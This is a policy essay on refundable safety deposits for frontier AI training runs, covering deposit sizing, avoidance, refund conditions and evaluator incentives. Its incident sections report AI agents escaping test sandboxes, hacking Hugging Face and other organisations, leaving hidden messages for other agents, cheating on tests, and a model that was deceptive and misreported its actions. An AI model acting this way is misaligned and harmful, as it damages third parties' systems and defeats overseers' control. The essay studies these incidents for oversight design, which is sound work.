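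Revenue is easy to check and roughly reflects what a company can afford. Anthropic's framework would make penalties rise with a developer's global revenue. However, revenue depends on past sales, which may have little to do with the training run. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). A deposit of 1 per cent of revenue would have risen from $46 million to $332 million, even if the company had trained the same model both times. OpenAI would have deposited about $131 million on its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, a figure that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes from press reports of OpenAI's accounts.

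Expected harm is the right basis for the deposit in theory, as the earlier model showed. But the deposit would be $500 million if the chance of disaster were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and $50 billion if it were 10 per cent, and nobody can say which figure is closest. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, bonds, insurance and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. This is a strong objection to a bond meant to compensate victims, but a much weaker one to a deposit that a developer loses for skipping a precaution.

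For a deposit of that second kind, the regulator can start from what the developer would gain by skipping the precautions. If skipping them saves C and the evaluator catches a violation with probability q, the deposit has to exceed C/q. If the precautions cost $150 million and q = 0.5, the deposit has to exceed $300 million. C should also include the value of time saved, so if skipping the precautions brought forward $100 million of profit, C would be $250 million and the threshold would rise to $500 million. Delay can be expensive even before counting lost sales. The Common Dreams piece reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it, so it would keep paying during a pause.

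One workable formula would use a standard cost. This would be the FLOP in the run multiplied by a market price per FLOP that the regulator published each year. The developer would owe 25 per cent of this cost or C/q, whichever was higher. The standard cost would avoid arguments over the developer's own accounts, and the C/q minimum would stop the deposit from shrinking with the price of chips.

### Higher rates for larger runs and lower rates for good records

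Larger runs may justify a higher rate, because they are more likely to produce abilities nobody has tested before. Suppose the developer deposits 10 per cent of the first $500 million of a run's cost and 30 per cent of the rest. A $200 million run then needs a deposit of $20 million, the $2 billion run needs $500 million, and a $10 billion run needs $2.9 billion. These bands also reduce the jump at the threshold. A run just below 10²⁶ FLOP owes nothing, while one just above it would owe $20 million under the bands and $50 million under a flat rate of 25 per cent.

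A discount for a good record is harder to justify. A developer whose runs each have a 20 per cent chance of failing will pass three times in a row about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a developer whose runs each have a 5 per cent chance. The safer developer is therefore only 1.7 times as likely to earn three refunds in a row, and a frontier developer might need several years to earn them. The discount would also favour established companies over newcomers, who have no record.

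A failure is more informative than a success because the riskier developer is four times as likely to fail. A regulator therefore has better grounds for raising the deposit after a forfeiture than for lowering it after a refund. Fines in Anthropic's framework would similarly rise with repeated violations.

### Why public figures are too weak to set the amount

The best public figures on the cost of frontier AI come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic would be the first standalone frontier developer to list, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and OpenAI has put off its listing until next year.

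Even Anthropic's IPO filing does not show what a training run costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. That sum could have paid for nearly three $2 billion runs, or for one run and thousands of experiments. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared resource and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

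Estimates of FLOP are also unreliable. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan could not tell whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. When a company doesn't publish the figure, outsiders have to multiply guesses about the number of chips, their speed in practice and the length of the run. If each guess is off by a factor of up to 1.5, the total could be off by a factor of about 3.4 in either direction. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the deposit on a 10²⁷ run should be $1 billion, but the estimate could be anywhere from $300 million to $3.4 billion. A regulator would need confidential records from the developer and its computing suppliers, and could correct the deposit after the run.

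### The effect on newcomers

A leading laboratory could easily afford a $500 million deposit. That is 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and about 0.4 per cent of the $131 billion that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the company has on hand.

A newcomer planning the same run would have to raise $2.5 billion instead of $2 billion, and would pay more for the money. If its investors expected a return of 25 per cent a year and the account paid 4 per cent, the carrying cost would be $105 million a year, five times the figure for the established developer. Over two years, that would add about 10 per cent to the cost of the run. A $500 million deposit would be significant even for an exceptionally well-funded start-up. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its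 first funding round, and the deposit would take up nearly 7 per cent of that.

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold spares start-ups and lets regulators focus on the most important companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic's thresholds would also cover only a small number of companies. An exemption makes sense for a start-up that trains small models, but not for one that can pay for a $2 billion run, because its model could be as dangerous as anyone else's even if its staff and sales are small. The deposit should therefore depend mainly on the size of the run, with the low first band as the concession to newcomers.

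Paying the deposit in instalments during a training run would help only a little, because the run lasts months and the money may stay in the account for years. A government could guarantee part of a newcomer's deposit, but the company would then have less of its own money at risk, and taxpayers would lose money if the company failed the refund test.

Few universities could reach the threshold with their own money, since a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost $200 million at the price assumed here. A university might reach it by using a national supercomputer, and academic ownership would not make the model safer. If the government guaranteed the deposit, a forfeiture would only move public money from one account to another. Losing access to the supercomputer would be a more effective penalty.

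Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Some of them are rich companies, so a blanket exemption would be hard to defend. Refunds are harder to design for these developers because they cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people run. If the law returned the deposit at publication, publishing the weights would become the quickest way to get the money back. The law could instead require stricter testing before publication, including attempts to remove the model's safeguards, and hold part of the deposit for as long as it would for a closed model. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a change to a model that can require a new risk assessment, and a deposit law could review the amount at the same point.

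### Splitting a run, using an affiliate or training abroad

A developer could divide a 10²⁷ FLOP run into eleven stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights and using less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A law that applied a 10²⁶ threshold to each stage separately would collect nothing. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by adding the compute used in the original training to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The total would be 10²⁷ FLOP however many stages the developer used.

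Rising rates give developers another reason to split a large training run into smaller ones. Under the bands described above, four $500 million runs would need deposits of $200 million in all, compared with $500 million for one $2 billion run. The law could prevent this by applying the bands to the total cost of a company's large runs over twelve months.

A developer might also try to avoid the deposit by splitting its business among several companies. The FRONTIER Act would stop a simple split from working, because it measures revenue and spending across a developer and its affiliates. But it defines affiliates only as companies that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A deposit law should cover both direct and indirect control, and should make both the company that directs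 the training run and the one that will own the weights responsible for the deposit.

It is not always clear which companies control others in this industry. According to the Hindustan Times, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A partner with a minority stake could train a model for a developer without counting as its affiliate under most definitions.

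If a developer trains abroad, a national regulator may not hear of the run until the model goes on sale. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, wherever their data centres are, and to those that have only started training a model. A deposit law could cover the same companies and bar a model from the market until its developer had paid the deposit. A developer that paid late should also owe the carrying cost it had avoided by not having its money tied up during training, because otherwise training abroad would be cheaper. The payment would still come too late to influence the training, and the rule would not affect a developer that used the model only in its own business overseas.

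The bank holding the deposit can check little more than whether the money arrived and who sent it. To find developers who should have paid a deposit but didn't, the regulator would need records from data centres. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 10²⁷ FLOP run lasting 90 days takes about 320,000 chips. A developer can hardly hide that many from the company that houses them, and splitting the run doesn't reduce the total chip-hours. But serving customers also takes large numbers of chips, often the same ones, so inspectors would need job logs as well as bills to tell training from serving.

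The penalty also has to exceed what a developer would save by avoiding the deposit. The FRONTIER Act would fine an unregistered large developer $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If a deposit law copied that figure, the developer in the running example could ignore the law and pay less than a fifth of its $20 million yearly carrying cost. The bill's fine for breaking an emergency order, up to $10 million a day, could reach $500 million in 50 days.

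### Who could require a deposit

Congress is the obvious body to create an American scheme, but it had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026) and is waiting in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

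The bill does not require a deposit, bond or insurance. Large developers would need a current registration to develop a frontier model, and would pay a fee to cover the cost of registration. Anyone who broke the rules could be fined or, for wilfully defying an emergency order, imprisoned for up to ten years. Congress could require proof of a deposit at registration, but companies would normally register only once a year, so the law would also need to require a separate notice before each training run.

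One section of the bill would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model, or impose conditions on it, because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. This limit probably would not apply to a deposit for ordinary training runs, but a separate deposit law could remove any doubt by expressly referring to the section.

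Anthropic has a competing bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Neither account mentions a deposit or bond, and the framework behind the draft proposes fines but no financial security. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a compulsory federal testing programme for developers that cross a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a programme could provide some of the tests that a refund would depend on.

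States could act sooner, but Congress might override them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that a wider federal draft, published in June, could displace three existing state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors developed as part of the same package, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting, including any rule that makes outside approval a condition of training. The ban would probably cover a state deposit that depended on an independent evaluator's verdict. A law requiring every hazardous business to show that it could pay for accidents might survive, because the bill exempts generally applicable laws.

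In its June framework, Anthropic says that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and only for the specific functions that the regime covers. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, including some of California's.

The EU could use the AI Act's existing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to decide who must pay a deposit. The Act relies on duties and fines and doesn't require a deposit, so the EU would probably have to amend it or pass a new law.

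The US executive branch has so far relied mostly on cooperation, although it intervened over new models in June. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to the Cato Institute, they promised internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. None of these four promises involves a deposit. The signatories could add one, but a new laboratory that had not signed would not have to pay it. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke a public promise.

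Developers that agreed among themselves to make training more expensive could also violate competition law. Anthropic's framework includes a request for antitrust exemptions so that companies can share intelligence about biological threats, and a joint deposit scheme might need a similar exemption.

Computing suppliers could require a deposit in their contracts, which would cover developers that had not signed any other agreement to pay one. Mint puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, almost all for computing, so such a term would be hard to avoid. But a supplier that owns shares in the developer may prefer the training run to go ahead quickly, and one that sells competing models could use a dispute over the deposit to delay a rival. An independent body would therefore have to decide whether the developer had met the terms.

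## Deciding when the money is returned

A deposit influences a developer only through the refund test. The earlier calculations represented that test with two probabilities, the chance that an unsafe run leads to forfeiture and the chance that a safe run does. Both depend on what the developer has to show and who checks it.

### Work, results and outcomes

A law could make the return of the deposit depend on the developer doing certain work, such as running the agreed tests and guarding the model's weights. It could instead require that the finished model pass an evaluation, or that no serious incident happen within a set period.

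Returning the deposit once a developer has completed a list of safety work rewards effort that an inspector can see, and the developer knows in advance what it has to do. The cheapest way to meet this condition without improving safety is to do the work badly, for instance by running a biological weapons test without trying hard to draw out what the model knows. A developer that helps to write the list can also keep it short. Under a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that this audit would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, so a developer could pass by promising little. To avoid this problem with a deposit, the regulator would have to write the minimum list itself.

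Tying the refund to test results rewards a safer model and leaves the developer free to decide how to make one. However, a developer can train the model on questions like those in the test, which raises its score without making it much safer. The developer can also submit one version for testing and sell another. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considers the existing tests for dangerous abilities inadequate and the science behind them underdeveloped. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute raised this possibility about its own simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

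A developer could instead submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how one might work. The developer writes the argument, and an independent reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. In the paper's example, the developer has to show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. It also has to write a new case once further training uses more than about 10 per cent as much computing as pretraining did.

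That expiry rule would suit a deposit because it stops a developer from passing with one model and selling a very different one. The risk figure would work less well, since no practical amount of testing can confirm a chance of one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who say that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. If a reviewer found the argument unconvincing, that would be a good reason to delay the refund but not a strong one for taking $500 million.

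A condition based on outcomes rewards what the public wants, and it covers dangers that nobody thought to test for. It works poorly for rare disasters. In the earlier example, a failed run had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, so about 99 of every 100 such runs would still earn a refund. The condition can be useful only for smaller, more frequent incidents, and a developer can meet it without improving safety by not looking for those incidents or not reporting them.

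### Returning the deposit in stages

This hypothetical schedule combines all three kinds of condition. The developer in the running example gets its $500 million back in three payments.

| When | What the developer has to show | Refund | Left in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an audit before release | It did the required work and the model passed its evaluations | 30%, or $150 million | $350 million |
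| One year later | No serious incident | 40%, or $200 million | $150 million |
| Two years later | No serious incident | 30%, or $150 million | Nothing |

At the 4 percentage points used earlier, the carrying cost is about $30 million if training and the audit take six months. Holding the full deposit until the end would cost $50 million. The saving matters most to a newcomer that borrowed the money at a high rate.

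Returning the deposit in stages also means that the developer has less to lose as time passes. During the second year after the audit, it stands to lose only $150 million if it neglects security. It may have replaced the model with a better one by then, but a thief could still retrain the old weights to cause harm.

The law also has to say what happens when a model fails the audit. Immediate forfeiture would be harsh, because testing before release is meant to find faults while the developer can still fix them. Unlimited retakes would be too lenient, because an unsafe model could eventually pass by chance. If a test misses 30 per cent of unsafe models and each attempt is independent, an unsafe model has a 66 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The regulator could allow a retake only after the developer had documented what it changed, and could use new questions each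 time.

### When the test is wrong

Suppose 10 of every 100 training runs are unsafe, and the test catches 70 per cent of the unsafe runs but also fails 5 per cent of the safe ones. On average, developers forfeit their money on seven unsafe runs and 4.5 safe ones, and get refunds for the other three unsafe runs. About 39 per cent of forfeitures are mistaken.

The next table shows what happens if the regulator adds a second test with the same error rates, or if fewer runs are unsafe to begin with. It assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic because two evaluators may well overlook the same danger.

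| Rule, per 100 runs | Unsafe runs that forfeit | Safe runs that forfeit | Share of forfeitures that are mistaken | Unsafe runs that get refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 7 | 4.5 | 39% | 3 |
| Forfeit only after failing both of two tests | 4.9 | 0.2 | 4% | 5.1 |
| Forfeit after failing either of two tests | 9.1 | 8.8 | 49% | 0.9 |
| One test, with only 2 unsafe runs | 1.4 | 4.9 | 78% | 0.6 |

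If there is only one test and failing it forfeits the whole deposit, a developer whose model is safe would lose $25 million on average. These error rates would also weaken the incentive to be careful. On the earlier curve, the developer would spend about $13 million extra on safety, compared with $35 million if the test were perfect.

The last row shows a problem for the regulator. If the deposit works and developers train fewer unsafe models, most of the remaining forfeitures will be mistakes, so complaints about the test will become more justified as the scheme succeeds.

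A regulator can reduce the damage by deciding on delay and forfeiture separately. One failed test could be enough to postpone the release and the refund, while forfeiture would require a second evaluator to reach the same conclusion. On these figures, the first test would delay seven of the ten unsafe runs, and only 0.2 safe runs in 100 would lose their deposits. However, 5.1 runs would get refunds despite being unsafe, unless their developers used the delay to fix them.

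With one test, 3.4 per cent of refunded runs are unsafe, compared with 10 per cent of all runs. A refund is therefore real evidence of safety but far from proof, although companies would probably advertise it as proof.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

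The staged schedule would not have covered this case. A model that is never released has no pre-release audit, so the one-year period without an incident would not have begun. The incident condition therefore has to apply from the first day of training and cover models that a developer uses only in-house.

Refund conditions on how the company does its work would have been more useful. An agent left the first message for other agents in a shared software store on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the response leaders didn't know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the store, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several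 such signs. If a refund condition had required OpenAI to investigate any escape from a test environment before continuing, it would probably have broken that condition weeks before anyone at Hugging Face was affected, and an evaluator could have confirmed the violation from its records.

Making the refund depend on test results would have added little, because a regulator could have learned very little about the model's restraint from its score. The test measured skill at hacking, and most of the agents had found the secret answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it.

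The case also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate OpenAI model, whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. If each training run has its own deposit, the law has to specify whether a developer can lose several deposits over one incident. It seems reasonable to judge separately how the developer handled each model, since otherwise a developer that had already lost one deposit would have less reason to control its other models.

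### Claude models in three organisations' systems

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and entered the real systems of three organisations. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

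The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, then published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model broke into its target but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against treating three unplanned incidents as a controlled comparison.

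Under an outcome condition, all three models would have been treated alike, because each entered somebody's system without permission. The focus under a work condition would have been the open connection. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both precautions are easy to specify and inspect.

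Anthropic and Irregular shared responsibility for the mistake. If a developer in that position could keep its deposit by blaming its contractor, it would have less reason to check the contractor's work. The developer should therefore be responsible to the regulator for its contractors' work, and could recover the money from them under its own contracts. An evaluator that helped cause an incident also should not judge whether the developer forfeits its deposit because of it.

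### What counts as a serious incident

Both cases look serious, but a law might not treat them that way. The June framework from Anthropic has a definition of a "critical safety incident" with four branches:

- someone steals the weights or maliciously alters them,
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm,
- developers lose control of a model and someone is injured or killed,
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

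The Claude cases appear to fall outside all four branches of the definition. The Hugging Face attack might fall under the last, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived the company or only went around its controls. Under a deposit law that borrowed this definition, the developer could get back the full $500 million after either event. The law would need another branch for a model that enters someone else's computer system without permission, and perhaps a partial forfeiture for less harmful intrusions.

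Khan expects any such definition to be difficult. A 2022 US law requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but four years later the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled. A list of specific events would be easier to apply than a general word such as "serious", but it would leave gaps as models gained new abilities.

### Refunding a developer that cancels a model

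OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

A developer should not lose its deposit for cancelling an unsafe model. If cancelling meant losing the whole $500 million, as failing the audit would, the developer could submit the model anyway. A 30 per cent chance of passing would be worth $150 million in expected refunds, plus whatever the model earned. With a full refund for cancelling, the developer is $350 million better off cancelling than submitting, before counting sales. The refund hardly makes failure attractive, because the developer has already lost much of what it spent on training.

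An immediate full refund would go too far, however, because a cancelled model still exists. Someone could steal its weights, or the developer could keep using it in-house. The Hugging Face case began with a model that was never for sale. The developer may also build later models on it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

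In the running example, the law could let the developer get the first $150 million back when it cancels. The developer could get the other $350 million back once an evaluator confirmed that it had deleted the weights, or after the usual two years if it kept them in secure storage. If the developer used the same base for another model, the $350 million would move to that model's deposit. This last rule would apply to GPT-6.1 Astra.

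A developer should not get a refund for cancelling a model if it had already broken the rules. Otherwise, a developer that had ignored its security duties could cancel just before an inspection and recover its money. The refund should protect a developer from losing money over a bad test result, but not for skipping a precaution or concealing an incident.

The regulator should also avoid using a company's internal test results as grounds for forfeiture. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra by its own standard, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. If failing its own tests could cost a developer $500 million, it would have a reason to run fewer tests or make them easier.

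### Making silence cost more than reporting

Suppose a developer with $350 million left in the account finds a serious incident that nobody else has noticed. If any serious incident means forfeiture, the developer loses the $350 million if it reports the incident, but if it keeps quiet, it loses the money only if someone else finds out. As far as the deposit is concerned, the developer does better by saying nothing.

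A discount for prompt reporting helps, but perhaps not enough. If a promptly reported incident costs the developer $70 million and a concealed one costs the full $350 million when discovered, reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. That chance may well have been lower for the Claude incidents. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, and the two organisations it had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed anything.

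The law could instead restart the waiting period after a promptly reported incident, without any forfeiture. Delaying the return of $350 million by a year would cost the developer $14 million, so reporting would cost less on average than concealment whenever the chance of discovery was above 4 per cent. The last two stages of the refund would then depend on whether the developer had kept to its precautions and reported what went wrong, rather than on whether an incident had occurred.

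This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a report can reveal that the developer skipped a precaution. Suppose the law reduces the penalty for a self-reported breach to $35 million. If a concealed breach has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealment would have to be at least $700 million for reporting to pay, which is twice what is left in the account. A deposit therefore needs to be combined with a separate fine for concealment, or with personal penalties for executives who hide incidents.

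A developer can also protect its deposit by not looking for incidents. No law required Anthropic to search its records. If there had been a 10 per cent chance of finding an incident that would cost it $350 million, the search would have had an expected cost of $35 million, plus staff time. The simplest remedy is to make such searches one of the required precautions. The developer would search its test records every few months, and an outside evaluator would check a sample.

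The reporting deadline matters too. Anthropic's framework would give a developer 15 days to report a critical incident, starting when it discovered the incident or learned facts that gave it reasonable grounds to believe one had happened. If the deadline began only at discovery, a company could benefit from not following up on warning signs like those at OpenAI in May. The framework would also require anonymous internal channels for employees' concerns and ban retaliation against anyone who reported in good faith.

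Public incident registers can provide a partial check on refund claims. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one such register with a summary written by AI, is dated a month after Anthropic announced the incidents. Such a register can help catch a developer that leaves a publicly admitted incident out of its refund claim, but it can't reveal an incident that only the developer knows about.

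### Who judges the evidence

Most current proposals rely on private evaluators. CNA reports that Anthropic's draft bill would require them to register with the US Commerce Department and examine developers and their models periodically. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

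The payment rule prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable verdict, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again. There are only about five frontier developers, so losing one as a client could cost an evaluator a fifth of its business. In its June framework, Anthropic uses the term "evaluator shopping" for the related practice of seeking out the most generous evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators could also be paid from a common industry fund. A $500 million refund seems large enough to justify both measures.

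According to DLA Piper, a wider federal draft from June would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that works on AI testing, license the private bodies that check developers. The FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives also relies on licensed bodies. They would assess a developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring, which suits refund conditions based on the developer's work better than conditions based on results. A proposal before the Massachusetts senate would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. That would mean about six inspections in the two years after the first refund. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it.

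The government could run the assessment itself. Khan argues that with so few frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. The government would need more access to the models, and more staff who understand them, than it has now. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. A deposit law should not treat a late evaluation as a pass, because an understaffed agency would then return money without checking anything. The government could instead keep the money in the account and pay the developer's carrying cost for the delay.

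The regulator should decide what the testers examine, whoever they are. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period included the attack, but not the warning signs in May or the agents' later break-in to a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. Even an accurate report might therefore not settle whether OpenAI had taken the required precautions.

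### Paying evaluators to stay alert

Paying evaluators for each unsafe developer they catch can fail, as *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains. In its model, AI companies must hire private regulators, whose role is similar to an evaluator's. A careful regulator spends one unit more than a careless one. In the main example, the careful regulator catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies and the careless one catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to be safe.

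Under a bounty, the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies. Companies behave safely when a regulator is careful, so a careful regulator catches nobody and loses the unit it spent. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator, but takes the payment back from any that fails to detect an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, a careful regulator whose companies behave safely keeps 0.2 after its costs. A careless regulator whose companies are unsafe ends up with nothing. Regulators do better by being careful whenever the payment is above one unit. In their simulations, many regulators became careful where society most needed it, though not all did. A much larger payment led to overregulation, because regulators kept slowing companies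 down even when the risks were low.

The government can take money back only if it discovers the missed cases, so it still needs its own monitoring. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that private regulators might refuse to join a business where one missed fault could ruin them, that they might collude with companies, and that nobody knows what detection rate to expect. Their simulations have 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copy whichever of their peers do best, and a handful of frontier developers may behave quite differently. The argument against pure bounties doesn't depend on those numbers, though, and seems sound wherever developers can see how hard an evaluator is looking.

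A deposit scheme could hold back part of the evaluator's fee. Suppose the evaluator earns $10 million for the pre-release audit, but $5 million of it stays in an account for two years. The evaluator loses that money if, during that time, someone finds a fault that a competent audit should have caught. The online discussion *Would more model evals teams be good* similarly suggests replacing evaluators' fees for service with some sort of insurance.

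This arrangement creates two problems. The developer and the evaluator both lose money if a fault is found after a favourable audit, so both have a reason to hide faults. A different evaluator should therefore handle the later stages of the refund. Also, an evaluator that loses money only for missed faults has a reason to fail models that are probably safe. It should also lose part of its fee when it fails a model without justification, or the 5 per cent error rate for safe runs could rise considerably.

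### A bounty pool for outside testers

In Breslav's sketch, many businesses would compete, at the developer's expense, for a bounty that grows with the cost of training. The competition is meant to create an industry of evaluators that keep getting better at finding faults. Developers could not deploy models that failed the safety criteria, but could otherwise keep improving their models' abilities. The notes also list a "decaying bounty pool" and the need to protect the developer's intellectual property.

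As an invented example, such a pool could start at 1 per cent of the training cost, or $20 million for the $2 billion run, and shrink by 10 per cent a week. A tester who reported a major fault on the first day could earn $20 million, but the same report after ten weeks would earn only about $7 million. Testers would have a reason to start quickly and report faults immediately. If the unclaimed money went back to the developer, the pool would work like a small refundable deposit.

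The pool has the same weakness as the bounties in the model by Bova and colleagues. If 10 per cent of models have a major fault and testers always find it on the first day, the testers together earn an average of $2 million per model. If twenty teams each spent $200,000 testing a model, their combined loss would average $2 million. If only 2 per cent of models were faulty, the average prize would fall to $400,000, and most teams would give up. Future developers might then become careless, knowing that few people were looking for faults. Paying selected teams a basic fee in addition to any bounty would keep some of them at work.

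Bova and colleagues also warn that evaluators paid by bounty might invent or exaggerate faults. Someone other than the tester would have to reproduce each fault before the pool paid out. Wider access is also a security risk, because testers may need versions of the model without its usual safeguards. The Claude incidents happened in an established partner's test environment, and dozens of small teams would probably be harder to supervise. The competition could begin with licensed teams working on computers that the regulator had inspected.

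### The account, appeals and forfeited money

The bank that holds the deposit should have no discretion over it. It would pay the developer when it receives a signed refund notice from the regulator, and pay out a forfeiture only after the time for an appeal has passed. The evaluator would establish the facts, and the regulator would apply the refund conditions to them. Separating these jobs makes a single mistake or bribe less likely to send $500 million to the wrong party.

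Anthropic's framework includes several limits that a deposit law could borrow. In one option, the agency could act only on a list of specific violations, not on its own assessment of risk. In another, it would have to ask a court to impose a penalty. Developers could also challenge decisions through an expedited review. A developer could appeal a forfeiture to a court or to a specialist tribunal with its own technical advisers. A tribunal would probably be better at weighing evidence about models, but the developer should still be able to take questions of law to a court.

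Appeals can correct many of the test's mistakes, but they also introduce some new ones. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the test led to 7 correct forfeitures and 4.5 mistaken ones. If appeals reverse 80 per cent of the mistaken forfeitures and 10 per cent of the correct ones, 0.9 mistaken and 6.3 correct forfeitures remain. The mistaken share of forfeitures falls from 39 to 12.5 per cent, while the number of unsafe runs with refunds rises from 3 to 3.7. That seems a good trade-off, unless a rich developer's lawyers can reverse far more than 10 per cent of its correct forfeitures.

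The money would stay in the account and earn interest during an appeal. A year's delay would add another $20 million to the developer's carrying cost, so the tribunal should have a deadline of perhaps three months. If the developer won, the government could reimburse that cost, which would also discourage the regulator from ordering forfeitures with weak justification.

As with other bonds, whoever keeps the forfeited money has a reason to find fault, so none of it should go to the regulator, the evaluator or rival developers. It could first cover reasonable clean-up costs for organisations such as those the Claude models entered, since these costs would usually be small compared with the deposit. The rest could go to the general treasury. If a legislature preferred to spend it on safety research, a separate body could award the grants, with a budget that didn't depend on how many developers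 failed that year.

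## Exempting fine-tuning: where developers would spend instead

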